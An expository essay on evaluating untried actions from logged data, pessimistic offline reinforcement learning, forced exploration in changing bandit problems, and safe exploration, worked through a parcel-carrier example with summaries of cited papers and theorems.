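Sequences of decisions make the weights far more extreme, since the ratios for each step multiply. If the recorded policy tosses a coin between two actions at each of 10 steps, and the judged policy always takes the first, only one history in 1,024 matches, and it has a weight of 1,024. With 20 steps the weight is about a million. Jiang and Xie point out that this can be wasteful. If the environment has only one state, even a moderate record has plenty of information about both actions, and the exact sequences shouldn't matter. Methods that use the states need a weaker form of coverage, in which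 the judged policy visits each state-action pair at most C times as often as the data include it. In the one-state example C is 2, however many steps there are. But these methods also need an assumption about the functions they use to represent long-run value.

The carrier faces no new physical danger in reading records, but they may give it false confidence. If the neighbour takes the untried route only on dry days, the 90% success rate holds only for dry days. An analyst can see that the data include no wet-day trips only if someone recorded the weather.

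Rare disasters are even harder to detect, because the neighbour's 100 trips in World B will probably include none. The neighbour would need about 3,000 trips without a loss to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per trip is below 1 in 1,000, which would take 82 years at one trip every ten days.

### Bounds when nobody has tried

Without relevant records, an untried action's mean reward is limited only by the range of possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the mean, and nothing in the data can narrow this range. For a policy that takes the action only some of the time, the range shrinks in proportion. If a carrier used the untried route one day in five and a route with a 60% success rate on the other days, it would succeed on between 0.8 × 60% = 48% and 48% + 20% = 68% of days. Economists call such ranges Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

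Worst-case bounds are most useful when the gap in the data is small. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) combines an ordinary estimate for the people the data cover with worst-case bounds for everyone else. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate by 30 points among the 90% of patients for whom there are good comparisons. Even if its effect on the other 10% could be anything from −100 to +100 points, the overall effect is between 17 and 37 points. The treatment therefore helps on average, though it might harm the other 10%.

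The difference in value between two policies can be known exactly even if neither policy's value is known. Suppose two delivery rules both use the untried route on Sundays and differ only in which familiar road they take on weekdays. The unknown value of the Sunday route cancels out when the two rules are compared. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) proves a general version of this result for choosing tools from logged data. The difference is determined only if both policies give the same probability to each action that the log doesn't support. The paper also describes a fallback that keeps the baseline's choice wherever the new policy would break this condition. This makes the comparison safe, but gives up the new policy's choices about actions whose value is unknown.

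To narrow the range for an untried action, one has to assume something. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) assume that similar situations have similar results. Write m(x) for the mean reward of an action in situation x, and d(x, y) for the distance between two situations. The assumption is that m changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the data show m at certain situations y, then in a new situation x

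max over y of ( m(y) − L × d(x, y) ) ≤ m(x) ≤ min over y of ( m(y) + L × d(x, y) ).

Suppose the neighbour takes the untried route only with a van that is at most half full, and succeeds 90% of the time with a half-full van. The carrier wants to know the success rate for a van that is 70% full, a distance of 0.2. With L = 0.5 the rate is between 80% and 100%, with L = 1 it is at least 70%, and with L = 2 it is at least 50%. If L is 4.5 or more, the range is 0% to 100% again. The known route succeeds 60% of the time, so a pessimistic carrier should switch if it can justify a value of L below 1.5.

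Khan and colleagues recommend that an analyst first state what a policy has to achieve, then work out how smooth the world must be for the policy to achieve it, and then judge whether that much smoothness is plausible. They advise against fixing L in advance.

They tried this on data from Yahoo's front page, which showed visitors articles at random in May 2009. They took one hour of data, covering 16,628 visits, and discarded records to imitate a more careful policy that never showed certain articles to visitors who seemed unlikely to click. They then estimated ranges for the click rates of policies that would show those articles more widely. With L = 1, the ranges were 73.5% narrower than the Manski bounds when 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap, and 91.5% narrower when 4.3% did. A model that simply extrapolated overestimated the click rates. For larger values of L, the ranges consistently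 overlapped with the 95% confidence interval from the random data.

Visible data can show that L is too small. If the neighbour's success rate falls from 98% with a van 40% full to 90% with one half full, L must be at least 0.8. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues on classifying yeast proteins, 10,000 observations ruled out L = 1 in every run. With L = 2 the range existed and contained the true value in 9.5% of runs, and with L = 3 in 96.9%. But no data can show that L is large enough, because the results may change much faster in situations that the data don't include. If the untried route crosses a bridge that collapses under a van more than 60% full, data from trips with lighter loads won't reveal this.

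This method also works only if somebody has taken the action in some situation. If nobody has, the agent must instead assume something about how the action's results relate to those of actions that have been tried. A shop that charges ten euros and sells to 40% of its visitors might assume that each extra euro changes that share by at most six percentage points. At eleven euros it would then sell to at least 34%, and take at least €3.74 per visitor, compared with €4.00 now. The range is narrow, but a pessimistic owner would still charge ten euros, because the worst case at eleven is better only if the owner can justify a limit below about 3.6 points per euro.

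### One parameter for two roads

With a stronger link between the routes, the carrier can use the known route's record to learn about the untried one. Suppose the carrier assumes that every kilometre of road has the same chance g of passing without a serious delay, so that a route of k kilometres succeeds with probability gᵏ. The known route is five kilometres long and the untried one is two. After 600 successes in 1,000 days, the known route's success rate is between 57% and 63%, so the untried route's is between 80% and 83%. The carrier can therefore reject the old claim that the untried route succeeds at most half the time, even though nobody has driven it.

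This doesn't contradict the argument that the agent can't find a hidden error from its own record. That argument concerns environments that match on the visited pairs and differ elsewhere. The carrier's new assumption rules out such environments, since environments with different values of g also differ on the known route. But the assumption doesn't change the world itself, and the record is still equally probable in World A and World B.

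The true success rate is 90% in World A and 40% in World B, so the new range excludes both. The range is narrow because the carrier has a lot of data about g, but it is wrong because the two roads don't share g. In World A the mistake does no harm, because the carrier switches, gains about 30 points, and soon sees that the road is even better than expected. In World B the carrier leaves a safe route for a worse one. After 20 trips it would expect about 16 successes but have about 8, which should make it suspicious, but by then it has already run a 2% risk of an irreversible loss.

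The carrier could test its assumption on a familiar three-kilometre road, where the assumption implies a success rate of about 74%. A matching result would be some evidence that distance affects success in this way on ordinary roads, but little evidence about a road with a weak bridge. Any test on visited pairs has this limit, because it doesn't check whether what holds for visited pairs also holds for unvisited ones.

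*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses records from several domains, such as countries or hospitals, to evaluate actions that are new or that the local policy never took. If one hospital never prescribes a drug and another does, the second hospital's results can help estimate the drug's effect at the first, provided their patients respond alike in the ways the method assumes.

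Lenders make the same kind of inference about applicants they turned down. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) fit a model of default to the loans that a bank made and apply it to the other applicants. Their data came from 7,414 applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 45% of them. Like the reweighting in the hiring study, this method works only if the data include everything important that the decision-makers saw, and if the decision-makers accepted some applicants of every kind.

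The true outcomes of unfunded applicants are unknown, so Coston and colleagues generated artificial ones from a model fitted to funded loans. This guaranteed that the pattern in funded loans also applied to unfunded applicants, so the experiment can't show whether it does at the bank. It does show that checking a model only on funded applicants can mislead even when the pattern applies to both groups. Such checks overstated the accuracy of some models. For every model, they understated the gap in predicted risk between disadvantaged regions and the rest.

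### What pessimistic offline learning guarantees

Offline reinforcement learning chooses a policy from a fixed set of records, with no further trials. A method that picks the action with the best average can make serious mistakes. If the records show two successes in two trips on one road and 600 successes in 1,000 trips on another, it picks the first road. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends of the two confidence intervals, about 16% and 57%, and picks the second.

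The guarantee for such methods follows from two short steps. Write V(π) for a policy's true value and W(π) for its worst-case value over the uncertainty set. The learned policy has the highest W, so its W is at least that of any comparison policy. If the set contains the truth, the learned policy's true value is also at least its worst-case value. Together, these give

V(comparison) − V(learned) ≤ V(comparison) − W(comparison).

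The learned policy can therefore fall short of the comparison policy by at most the amount that the worst case underestimates that policy's performance. For the known route, this is 60% − 57%, or three points. For the untried route in World A, if the carrier assumes nothing about it, the bound is 90% − 0%, or 90 points. The carrier actually loses 30 points by staying on the known route, which is within the bound.

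Uehara and Sun (2021) prove a general version in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*. They keep every model that fits the records almost as well as the best one, and choose the policy with the best worst case among them. With high probability, the shortfall against any comparison policy is at most a constant times

√( C × log(number of models) / n ) / (1 − γ)²,

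where n is the number of records, γ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less, and C measures how well the records cover the comparison policy. A policy with C = 100 needs a hundred times as much data as one with C = 1 for the same guarantee. If the records tell nothing about what a policy would do, C is infinite and there is no guarantee at all.

Earlier results often required the data to cover every policy the agent might choose. Uehara and Sun require this only for the comparison policy, which doesn't have to be the best one. Their C also takes shared structure into account, because it compares the models' errors along the comparison policy with their errors on the data. If every model has a single g for both roads, C for the untried route is about 1.8, although the carrier has never used it. Similarly, if a state consists of components that evolve with limited dependence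 on each other, the data need to cover each component but not every combination.

These results assume that the true environment is in the class of models. If it isn't, the second step of the proof can fail, depending on the direction of the error. In World A, the carrier's models overstate the danger, so the step still holds. In World B, they leave out the irreversible loss, so once the known route has closed, the carrier sets out and can do worse than it would by staying at home, a policy it was never uncertain about.

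Jiang and Xie state a theorem that separates the two roles of such assumptions. The class of value functions must contain the true value function of every policy the method might choose, so that the worst-case estimate stays below the policy's true value. The theorem requires a stronger condition only for the comparison policy, to keep its worst-case estimate from being far too low.

Some methods guarantee performance relative to a reference policy, such as the one already in use. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores each policy by its smallest advantage over the reference across all the models and chooses the policy with the highest score. The reference scores zero against itself, so the chosen policy scores at least zero, and it is never worse than the reference if the truth is among the models. If the truth is only close to one of them, the proof has an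 extra error term, which is small only if the closeness extends to wherever the chosen policy goes. Records from elsewhere can't establish that. With the known route as the reference, the untried route scores 20% − 60% = −40 points, so the carrier meets the guarantee by staying on the known route and never finds out how good the untried one is.

Jiang and Xie note that pessimism about regret can lead to a different choice from pessimism about reward. For the carrier with the wider set, the untried route could succeed anywhere from 20% to 95% of the time. The known route has the better worst-case reward, but always taking it could lose 35 points compared with the better route, and always taking the untried one could lose 40. To minimise its largest possible regret, the carrier would take the untried route on about 47% of days, which limits the expected loss to 19 points. This is an equally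 cautious policy in its own way, and the carrier would discover World A within weeks.

### Who visited the failure states

Jiang and Xie observe that the literature on robust decision processes usually takes the uncertainty set as given and leaves open where it came from. Cohen and Hutter object to the common assumption in robust methods that the transition probabilities are known to within some tolerance. That tolerance has to hold everywhere, so an agent can reach the required accuracy only by exploring, and it would have to observe every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

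Estimating a probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes almost 400 observations. If one of the state-action pairs is driving a full van onto a bridge that might not hold it, that means driving onto the bridge almost 400 times.

The objection has less force against methods that widen their margins where observations are few, as Grand-Clément suggests. These methods don't assume knowledge of the failure states, so they also provide no guarantees about policies that go near them. A simulator can supply the missing visits, and people can judge hypothetical trajectories that nobody has driven, but the results are then only as reliable as the simulator or the people are about those states. Cohen and Hutter's own agent needs the true model to be somewhere in its class of models, but doesn't need uniform accuracy. They make this plausible by letting the class include every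 computable environment, which requires calculations that no real computer could carry out.

Data from real visits exist only because someone took the risk of trying the actions. A designer who keeps records for later use, without knowing which policies people will want to judge, has to give every action some probability. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing all actions with equal probability then minimises the worst-case error of importance weighting. It adds that this means taking undesirable actions, and that a designer with some knowledge of the rewards can do better. On a news page, random choice means some visitors see a dull article. In medicine, patients would bear the consequences, and Khan and colleagues note that such a policy can be ethically or financially prohibitive when the stakes are high.

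Those who came to harm may also be missing from the data. In World B, each trip on the untried route carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of irreversible loss. Suppose 1,000 carriers each make 100 trips on it, and any carrier that suffers such a loss closes and its records are lost. About 95 carriers close. The other 905 have records of some 90,500 trips without a loss, from which an analyst would conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 30,000.

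## How much reward deliberate probing costs

An agent that can't get records from elsewhere can still collect its own by probing. A probe is an action that the agent takes for the information it gives and that its current policy would not otherwise choose. As long as the agent can recover from every mistake, it loses only reward by probing, and sometimes it loses none.

In all of the parcel carrier's models, the untried route's success rate is 50% or less, so the probability of five successes in five trips is at most 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. A carrier that tests at the usual 5% level can therefore reject every model if all five trips succeed. In World A, where the route succeeds on 90% of days, all five succeed 59% of the time. A test with twenty trips is much more reliable. The probability of fifteen or more successes is at most 2.1% under the carrier's models, but 98.9% in World A.

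The worst model gives the untried route a 20% chance of success, compared with 60% for the known one, so the pessimist expects to lose up to 5 × 0.4 = 2 deliveries by probing five times. In World A, the five probes actually bring an expected gain of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 deliveries. A carrier that probes five times and switches if all five trips succeed gains about 178 deliveries on average over 1,000 days, mostly after the switch. If the switch were a mistake, the carrier would soon find out, because it would be using the new route every day.

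### Why a pessimist refuses a probe that would pay

Over 1,000 days, never probing earns 600 deliveries under every model in the carrier's set. Probing five times and then deciding earns about 598 under the worst model, so the max-min rule rejects that plan. With the wider set, which runs from 20% to 95%, the same plan would gain about 271 deliveries under the best model and lose about 2 under the worst, but the rule would still reject it.

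Someone therefore has to impose the probe from outside the rule, and a small doubt about the models is enough to justify it. Suppose a designer gives World A a probability of 2% and otherwise expects the carrier's worst model to be right. Five probes would then gain about 3.6 deliveries in expectation and lose just under 2, ignoring any risk of irreversible loss.

### Options that improve while nobody tries them

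A single batch of probes is enough only if the world stays the same. Suppose the carrier has found that the other route succeeds on just 40% of days and has gone back to the known one. Roadworks could later raise that figure to 90% without affecting the known route, and the carrier's record would show no sign of it. The carrier has to keep probing to notice the improvement, and until it comes, each probe loses an average of 0.2 deliveries.

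Suppose for simplicity that one trip is enough to notice the new road. If the carrier spreads n probes evenly over T days, the gaps between them last about T/n days. An improvement can appear and disappear within a gap without the carrier noticing, which loses 0.3 deliveries for each day the improvement lasts. The table shows both losses for 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

| Probes | Days between probes | Cost of the probes if nothing changes | Loss if an improvement fills one gap |
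|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 300 |
| 122 | 82 | 24 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 3 |

The two losses are equal when 0.2n = 0.3T/n. The carrier then makes about 1.2√T probes, and each loss is about 0.24√T deliveries. If the period were a hundred times as long, the number of probes and the losses would be ten times as large.

Garivier and Moulines proved in 2011 that better timing of probes can't avoid this trade-off. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) restates their result. If a policy has regret R over T rounds in a world that never changes, there is another world, with at most two changes, in which its regret is at least a constant times T/R.

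A policy that makes n probes on average over T rounds in the fixed world can miss an improvement lasting T/(2n) rounds. If the T rounds are divided into 2n equal blocks, the average block contains half a probe, so in at least one block the chance of any probe is at most 50%. Suppose the neglected option improves at the start of that block and falls back at its end. Until the policy tries the option, it observes only what it would have observed in the fixed world, so with a probability of at least 50% it misses the whole improvement. Random timing doesn't help, because the argument uses only the policy's probabilities of probing.

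A policy that limits its regret to about √T in every changing world must also have regret of about √T in fixed worlds. In linear control, the best learning rules have regret of order √T when the best gain can change without any visible sign.

Policies designed for a fixed world try an option less and less once it looks inferior, and in such a world their regret can grow as slowly as log T. With success rates of 40% and 60%, the best of these policies make about 12 ln t trips on the worse route in the first t days, so the gap between those trips is about 8% of the time elapsed. Over ten million days, a policy like this makes about 200 such trips, and halfway through, the gap is about 400,000 days. If the worse route improves only during that gap, the policy misses the improvement and forgoes about 120,000 deliveries. With about 3,900 evenly spaced probes, the carrier could have limited the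 losses from probing and from a missed improvement to about 770 deliveries each.

Besson and colleagues mention two settings in which other researchers achieved logarithmic regret without forced probes. In one, all the options change noticeably at the same time, so the familiar option reveals the change. In the other, rewards can only fall, so a neglected option never improves. The carrier can't confirm either assumption from its own record, because both involve the road it doesn't use.

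### Old results can swamp new ones

Regular probes may achieve little if the agent averages the new results with all the old ones. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows this for a simple rule, ε-greedy. The rule picks an option at random in a fixed share ε of rounds and otherwise picks the option with the best average so far. In the paper's example, one option always pays 0.5, while another pays 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second.

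Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and two options, and ε is 10%. The rule tries the second option about 250 times in the first half and earns nothing from it. After the change, it needs about 250 successes to bring that option's average up to 0.5, which takes the whole second half at the same rate of probing. A higher ε doesn't help, because it adds failures before the change as well as successes after it. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every ε, the worst-case regret is at least T/8.

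They also prove that regret can grow in proportion to T under the UCB rule, which picks the option with the highest estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. A common remedy is to use only results from a recent window of rounds. But a short window makes the agent keep relearning which option is better, and a long one keeps outdated results. For any window length, the standard version's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), even if the world changes at most once. Other methods achieve about √T in the same worlds. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Earlier analyses found a better rate for windows, but they held the difference between the options fixed as T grew.

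### Schedules for forced exploration

An agent can avoid much of this relearning by discarding old results only when it has evidence of a change. To get that evidence, it needs a detector, which is a statistical test on each option's results, and enough fresh results from the options it rarely chooses for the test to work. Researchers call the trials that supply these results forced exploration.

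Older methods devote a fixed share α of rounds to such trials. With A options, N changes and T rounds, the trials take up αT rounds. After each change, the detector needs about log T new results from the affected option, which takes about (A/α) × log T rounds. The total loss,

αT + N × (A/α) × log T,

is smallest when α = √(A × N × log T / T), and regret is then of order √(A × N × T × log T). With two options, one change and 10,000 rounds, α is about 4%. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, who set out this balance, prove that no algorithm can do better than order √(A × N × T) in the worst case. Their proof would apply even to a policy that knew when the changes would come.

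The fixed rate requires the designer to know N in advance. Besson and colleagues avoid this by raising α after every alarm, in proportion to the square root of the number of alarms so far. Huang and colleagues use the same schedule in a procedure that lets a designer combine any algorithm that has regret of about √T in a fixed world with any detector that needs only about log T results. After an alarm, the procedure discards all results and starts again. The guarantee assumes that every change exceeds some minimum size and that successive changes are at least about √(T × log T) rounds apart, or roughly 1,070 rounds in a run of 100,000.

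Huang and colleagues simulated runs of 100,000 rounds with five options and changes at random times. The table gives the average regret over 2,000 runs for four of the methods.

| Method | A change every 32 rounds | Every 316 rounds | Every 10,197 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, no detector | 17,044 | 13,877 | 7,563 |
| M-klUCB, fixed rate, knows how often changes occur | 23,635 | 12,343 | 3,513 |
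| MASTER, a general method with a near-optimal guarantee | 16,481 | 14,764 | 13,289 |
| Modular procedure, best overall combination | 13,247 | 6,191 | 972 |

The earlier method of Besson and colleagues did almost as well as the modular procedure. When changes came every 32 rounds, the modular detectors found only 2% to 5.7% of them, but the procedure still had the lowest regret of the four, although its guarantee didn't apply. When changes were rare, the detectors found up to 88.5% of them. The combination with the most detections had about twice the regret of the best one, so catching more changes doesn't necessarily increase reward. MASTER did poorly because its detection test never triggers in runs of realistic length (under 143 billion rounds), according to earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite.

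Huang and colleagues also compared their best combination with and without forced exploration, over ten million rounds with about 126 changes. Average regret was 20,729 with forced exploration and 22,260 without it. They take this as confirmation that forced exploration helps, but each figure is an average of only 20 runs, and the difference is smaller than its standard error.

The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden changes. On average, the detectors raised an alarm 35 rounds after a change, with or without forced exploration. The schedule forced a trial of each option only once every 3,000 to 35,000 rounds, so nearly all these alarms must have come from options the algorithm was using anyway. The lower bound, by contrast, concerns the case in which only a neglected option changes.

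The schedule in *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) also doesn't require the number of changes in advance, but it probes less often the longer it goes without an alarm. With two options and a simple choice of settings, it forces a trial of both options 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on (the square numbers) rounds after the last alarm. After 10,000 rounds without an alarm, it has forced 100 trials of each option, and the next is about 200 rounds away. A stretch of s rounds without an alarm therefore contains about 2√s forced trials. If alarms divide T rounds into M stretches, the total number of forced trials is at most about 2√(MT), so the amount of probing adjusts to the number of changes.

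An improvement that comes after a long quiet period takes longer to find. Trying each option five more times takes about 1,000 rounds after 10,000 quiet ones, and about 10,000 after a million. Li and colleagues nevertheless prove a regret bound of order √(K × M × T × log T), where K is the number of options. They assume that each stretch between changes is long enough compared with the square root of the previous stretch's length. One of their detectors also requires a known minimum size for the changes.

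In their main simulation, with 20,000 rounds and five stretches, a detector with diminishing exploration had the lowest regret of the methods they compared. This is evidence of how the method performs in practice, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the detector's window held 200 results, fewer than their formula requires even for the largest possible change. With 100 stretches, the fixed-rate methods did badly because they probed heavily and still missed many changes. M-klUCB probably had the same problem in the first column of the table above, where it did worse than UCB with no detector.

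Some changes don't affect which option is best, and restarting after them loses reward needlessly. An extension by Li and colleagues compares the option that triggered the alarm with the current favourite, and restarts only if that option now looks better. The bound then depends on how often the best option changes, though the method must be given the smallest difference between the best option and the others.

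The agent in *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (Qi, Guo and Zhu, 2024) has no detector. It picks the option with the best average unless it has neglected another for longer than a set limit, and the paper compares rules for setting that limit. Over ten million rounds in a fixed world, a constant limit of √T forces about 3,200 trials of a neglected option, and a limit that grows by one round each time forces about 4,500. A limit that grows by about 6% each time forces only about 220, and regret then grows like (log T)² instead of √T.

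Growing limits are dangerous when the environment changes, because they eventually exceed the time remaining and the trials stop. Qi and colleagues therefore reset the limit at regular intervals and average only recent results. With 100,000 rounds and five changes, their formula for the exponential schedule gives an interval of about 1,600 rounds, with some 40 forced trials of each option per interval. If the number of changes is constant, regret grows like √T × log T with the exponential limit and roughly like T^(3/4) with the other two. These rates omit a constant that rises steeply as the difference between the options shrinks. The exponential schedule was competitive with other methods in simulations, but the simulations with changes were averaged over only ten runs.

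### What a probing budget can certify

So far, the carrier has needed only one trip to notice the new road. If it can observe only whether each trip succeeds or fails, it needs many more trips, and the number depends on the difference in success rate. The table gives the number of probes needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a route's success rate is above 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The last column shows how much reward the carrier would lose on the same probes if the route were worse by that margin.

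| Difference from the known route | Probes | Cost if the route is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 14 | 4 deliveries |
| 10 points | about 140 | 14 |
| 3 points | about 1,600 | 49 |
| 1 point | about 14,800 | 148 |

The number of probes needed to tell which of two routes is better grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in their average reward, because random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. The total reward lost grows only with 1/Δ, since each probe of the worse route loses about Δ. But the daily benefit of finding a better route also shrinks with Δ, so a small improvement takes much longer to make up for the reward lost in finding it.

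Probes spread over time can rule out only improvements that are large enough and have lasted long enough. With 122 probes over 10,000 days, the carrier makes 14 probes in about 1,150 days, so it can be fairly confident of noticing a 30-point improvement that lasts a little over three years. For a 10-point improvement, it would need about 11,500 days, longer than the whole period. If there were several neglected routes, it would have to divide the same 122 probes among them.

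A detector that doesn't know the old success rate also needs results from before the change. Besson and colleagues estimate that it needs about (1/Δ²) × ln(1/δ) results before the change and as many after it, where Δ is the size of the change and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. Their regret bound also contains a factor of 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the smallest change, so halving that size quadruples the bound. They suggest that this factor may come from a proof that requires the detector to catch every change, however small.

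AdSwitch, which Auer and colleagues developed and Besson and colleagues describe, avoids the factor by checking for small changes less often. It picks a size Δ at random, with probability proportional to Δ, and then makes about 1/Δ² trials in a row to check for a change of that size. A check for a 10-point change is 16 times as long as one for a 40-point change but happens a quarter as often, so checks for 10-point changes use four times as many trials in total. The method's guarantee is near-optimal, but it needs so much computation that Besson and colleagues could include only a modified version, and only in short simulations. Their own method did much better in those simulations.

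Some errors are too small to be worth finding. If the other route were one point better than the known one, switching would gain the carrier 100 deliveries over 10,000 days. Testing for a difference that small takes 14,800 trips, more than the period allows, and would lose the carrier 148 deliveries if the other route were one point worse.

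## The harm that probing can do

In World B, the carrier can lose more than a few deliveries by probing, because one trip in 1,000 on the untried route ends in an irreversible loss. Twenty probes would make it fairly clear that the route is worse than the known one, but they would carry a 2% risk of disaster. The carrier would also learn almost nothing about how likely a disaster is, since 98% of carriers would finish all twenty without one.

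### Counting trips without a disaster

Suppose the carrier wants to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a loss is below 1 in 1,000 per trip. It plans n trips and accepts the claim if none of them ends in a loss. If the true chance is p, the probability of n safe trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A route with a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000 should pass the test at most 5% of the time, so

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

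That is about 3,000 trips, or more than eight years at one trip a day. World B has exactly this risk, so a carrier that attempts the test there has about a 95% chance of suffering the loss before finishing it.

For small p, the required number of trips is about 3/p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 100 takes about 300 trips, and ruling out a risk of 1 in a million takes about three million. Because the number of trips grows as the risk shrinks, testing a route whose risk is exactly p causes about three losses on average, however small p is, if the trips continue after each loss. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, a thousand carriers could make three trips each. Each would run a risk of only about 0.3%, but the expected total would still be three losses.

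A lower standard of proof shortens a direct trial but still leaves a substantial risk of loss. A carrier that accepts 50% confidence needs only 693 trips without a loss, but if the route's loss rate is exactly at the limit, there is a 50% chance of a loss during those trips. The confidence level always equals the chance of a loss at the limiting rate. For example, 95% confidence requires a test that such a route would pass only 5% of the time, so the test would end in a loss the other 95% of the time.

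The test is fairly safe only if the route is much safer than claimed. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per trip, the carrier has a 26% chance of a loss during the 3,000 trips. That chance falls to 5% only if the true risk is about 1 in 58,000. A carrier with good reason to believe the risk is that low would hardly need the test.

### Agents that must try everything

The carrier can at least decide not to run the test. An agent with a certain kind of performance guarantee can't, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove. The guarantee is strong asymptotic optimality. Let V*(h) be the best expected future reward that any policy could achieve after history h, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V(h) be what the agent's own policy achieves. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose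 probabilities a computer could calculate,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as the history grows, with probability 1.

Both values are measured from the agent's present position, so an agent in a trap is optimal once it does as well as the trap allows. Low regret is a much more demanding goal because it compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps. The theorem shows that even the less demanding goal is dangerous.

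Cohen and colleagues assume that, in the true environment, the agent can never get close to maximal reward for the rest of time. They call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it, each with at least some fixed chance of success, such as one in 1,000.

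One such event is the agent's own destruction. If the agent is never destroyed, it must at some point lose the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others. A chess program never had the ability to destroy itself, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will be destroyed or incapacitated.

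The proof uses the argument about hidden errors. Suppose the carrier has this guarantee but gives up the untried route for good after 500 trips. One can describe an environment that matches the true one exactly until the 501st trip on that route and then gives maximal reward forever. The carrier never makes that trip, so its record has the same distribution in both environments. But in the invented environment, one more trip would bring a value of 1, while the carrier keeps getting less. The difference never shrinks to zero, which contradicts the guarantee.

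The same reasoning applies after any number of trips, and to any finite plan that a computer could carry out, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often. An imaginary heaven keeps it from ever settling on a policy, which is the opposite of what happens under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where an imaginary hell stops the agent from ever leaving its policy.

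If each attempt causes an event with probability at least ε, the probability of avoiding it through N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this bound is 5% after 3,000 attempts, as in the carrier's test.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap closes only on average over time. They also discuss three existing agents that have one kind of guarantee or the other. All three try everything, even if the true environment contains a heaven. One regularly picks an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

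The theorem sets no time limit, so an agent that tried dangerous plans rarely enough could last for ages. The theorem also depends on the guarantee covering a wide range of environments, because the contradiction comes from one that nobody would consider plausible. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes a narrower class, called ergodic environments, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed for such environments may fail catastrophically in a real one.

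An agent can also escape by giving up the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward under its own beliefs and may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays ½. Another pays 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else never pays, which the agent considers 50% likely. Each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. At the start there is a 25% chance that the uncertain action already pays, so trying it once has a value of

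0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that it will ever pay is now 1 in 103, and another trial is worth at most about 0.455. The agent never tries again. If the action starts to pay at step 200, the agent goes on collecting ½ forever when it could have had 1.

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop probing. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. They propose an agent that aims only to do at least as well as a mentor. Another modest goal is to find the best option the agent can reach while staying within states it can show to be safe.

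### Expanding outward from a safe region

So far, the carrier has recorded only deliveries and losses on its test trips. If it could also measure how close each trip came to a loss, a few trips might be enough to show that danger was near. Suppose the danger is a weak bridge, and a sensor shows how many millimetres further the bridge could sag before it failed. The carrier wants to know how heavily it can load the van, and it requires a margin of at least 5 mm on every trip, including the test trips.

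Safe exploration methods deal with problems of this kind. They need a starting point that somebody already knows to be safe, and an assumption that makes results there informative about nearby options. One common assumption is a Lipschitz bound, the same limit on the rate of change that Khan and colleagues use for untried actions. If the margin changes by at most L for each percentage point of load, a new load x′ counts as safe when, for some load x already tested,

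y − E − L × |x − x′| ≥ h,

where y is the measured margin at x, E is the largest possible measurement error, and h is the required margin.

Suppose L = 1 and the sensor's error is negligible. The carrier starts with a van 20% full and measures a margin of 30 mm. The margin can fall by 25 mm before it reaches the required 5 mm, so every load up to 45% is safe. At 45% the carrier measures 17.5 mm, which makes loads up to 57.5% safe. At 57.5% it measures 11.25 mm, which raises the safe limit to 63.75%.

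This rule is pessimistic too, since it assumes the margin falls as steeply as L allows. But each measurement improves the worst case for loads the carrier hasn't tried, so a cautious carrier can still move beyond the loads it started with.

Suppose that one of the girders gives way gradually above a load of 60%, so that the margin drops by 10 mm per point instead of 0.5. The carrier tries a load of 63.75% and the bridge collapses. The three earlier measurements gave no warning. They lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.5 mm per point, half the assumed limit, so L = 1 seemed generous. The first pair of measurements that could refute that limit includes the collapse.

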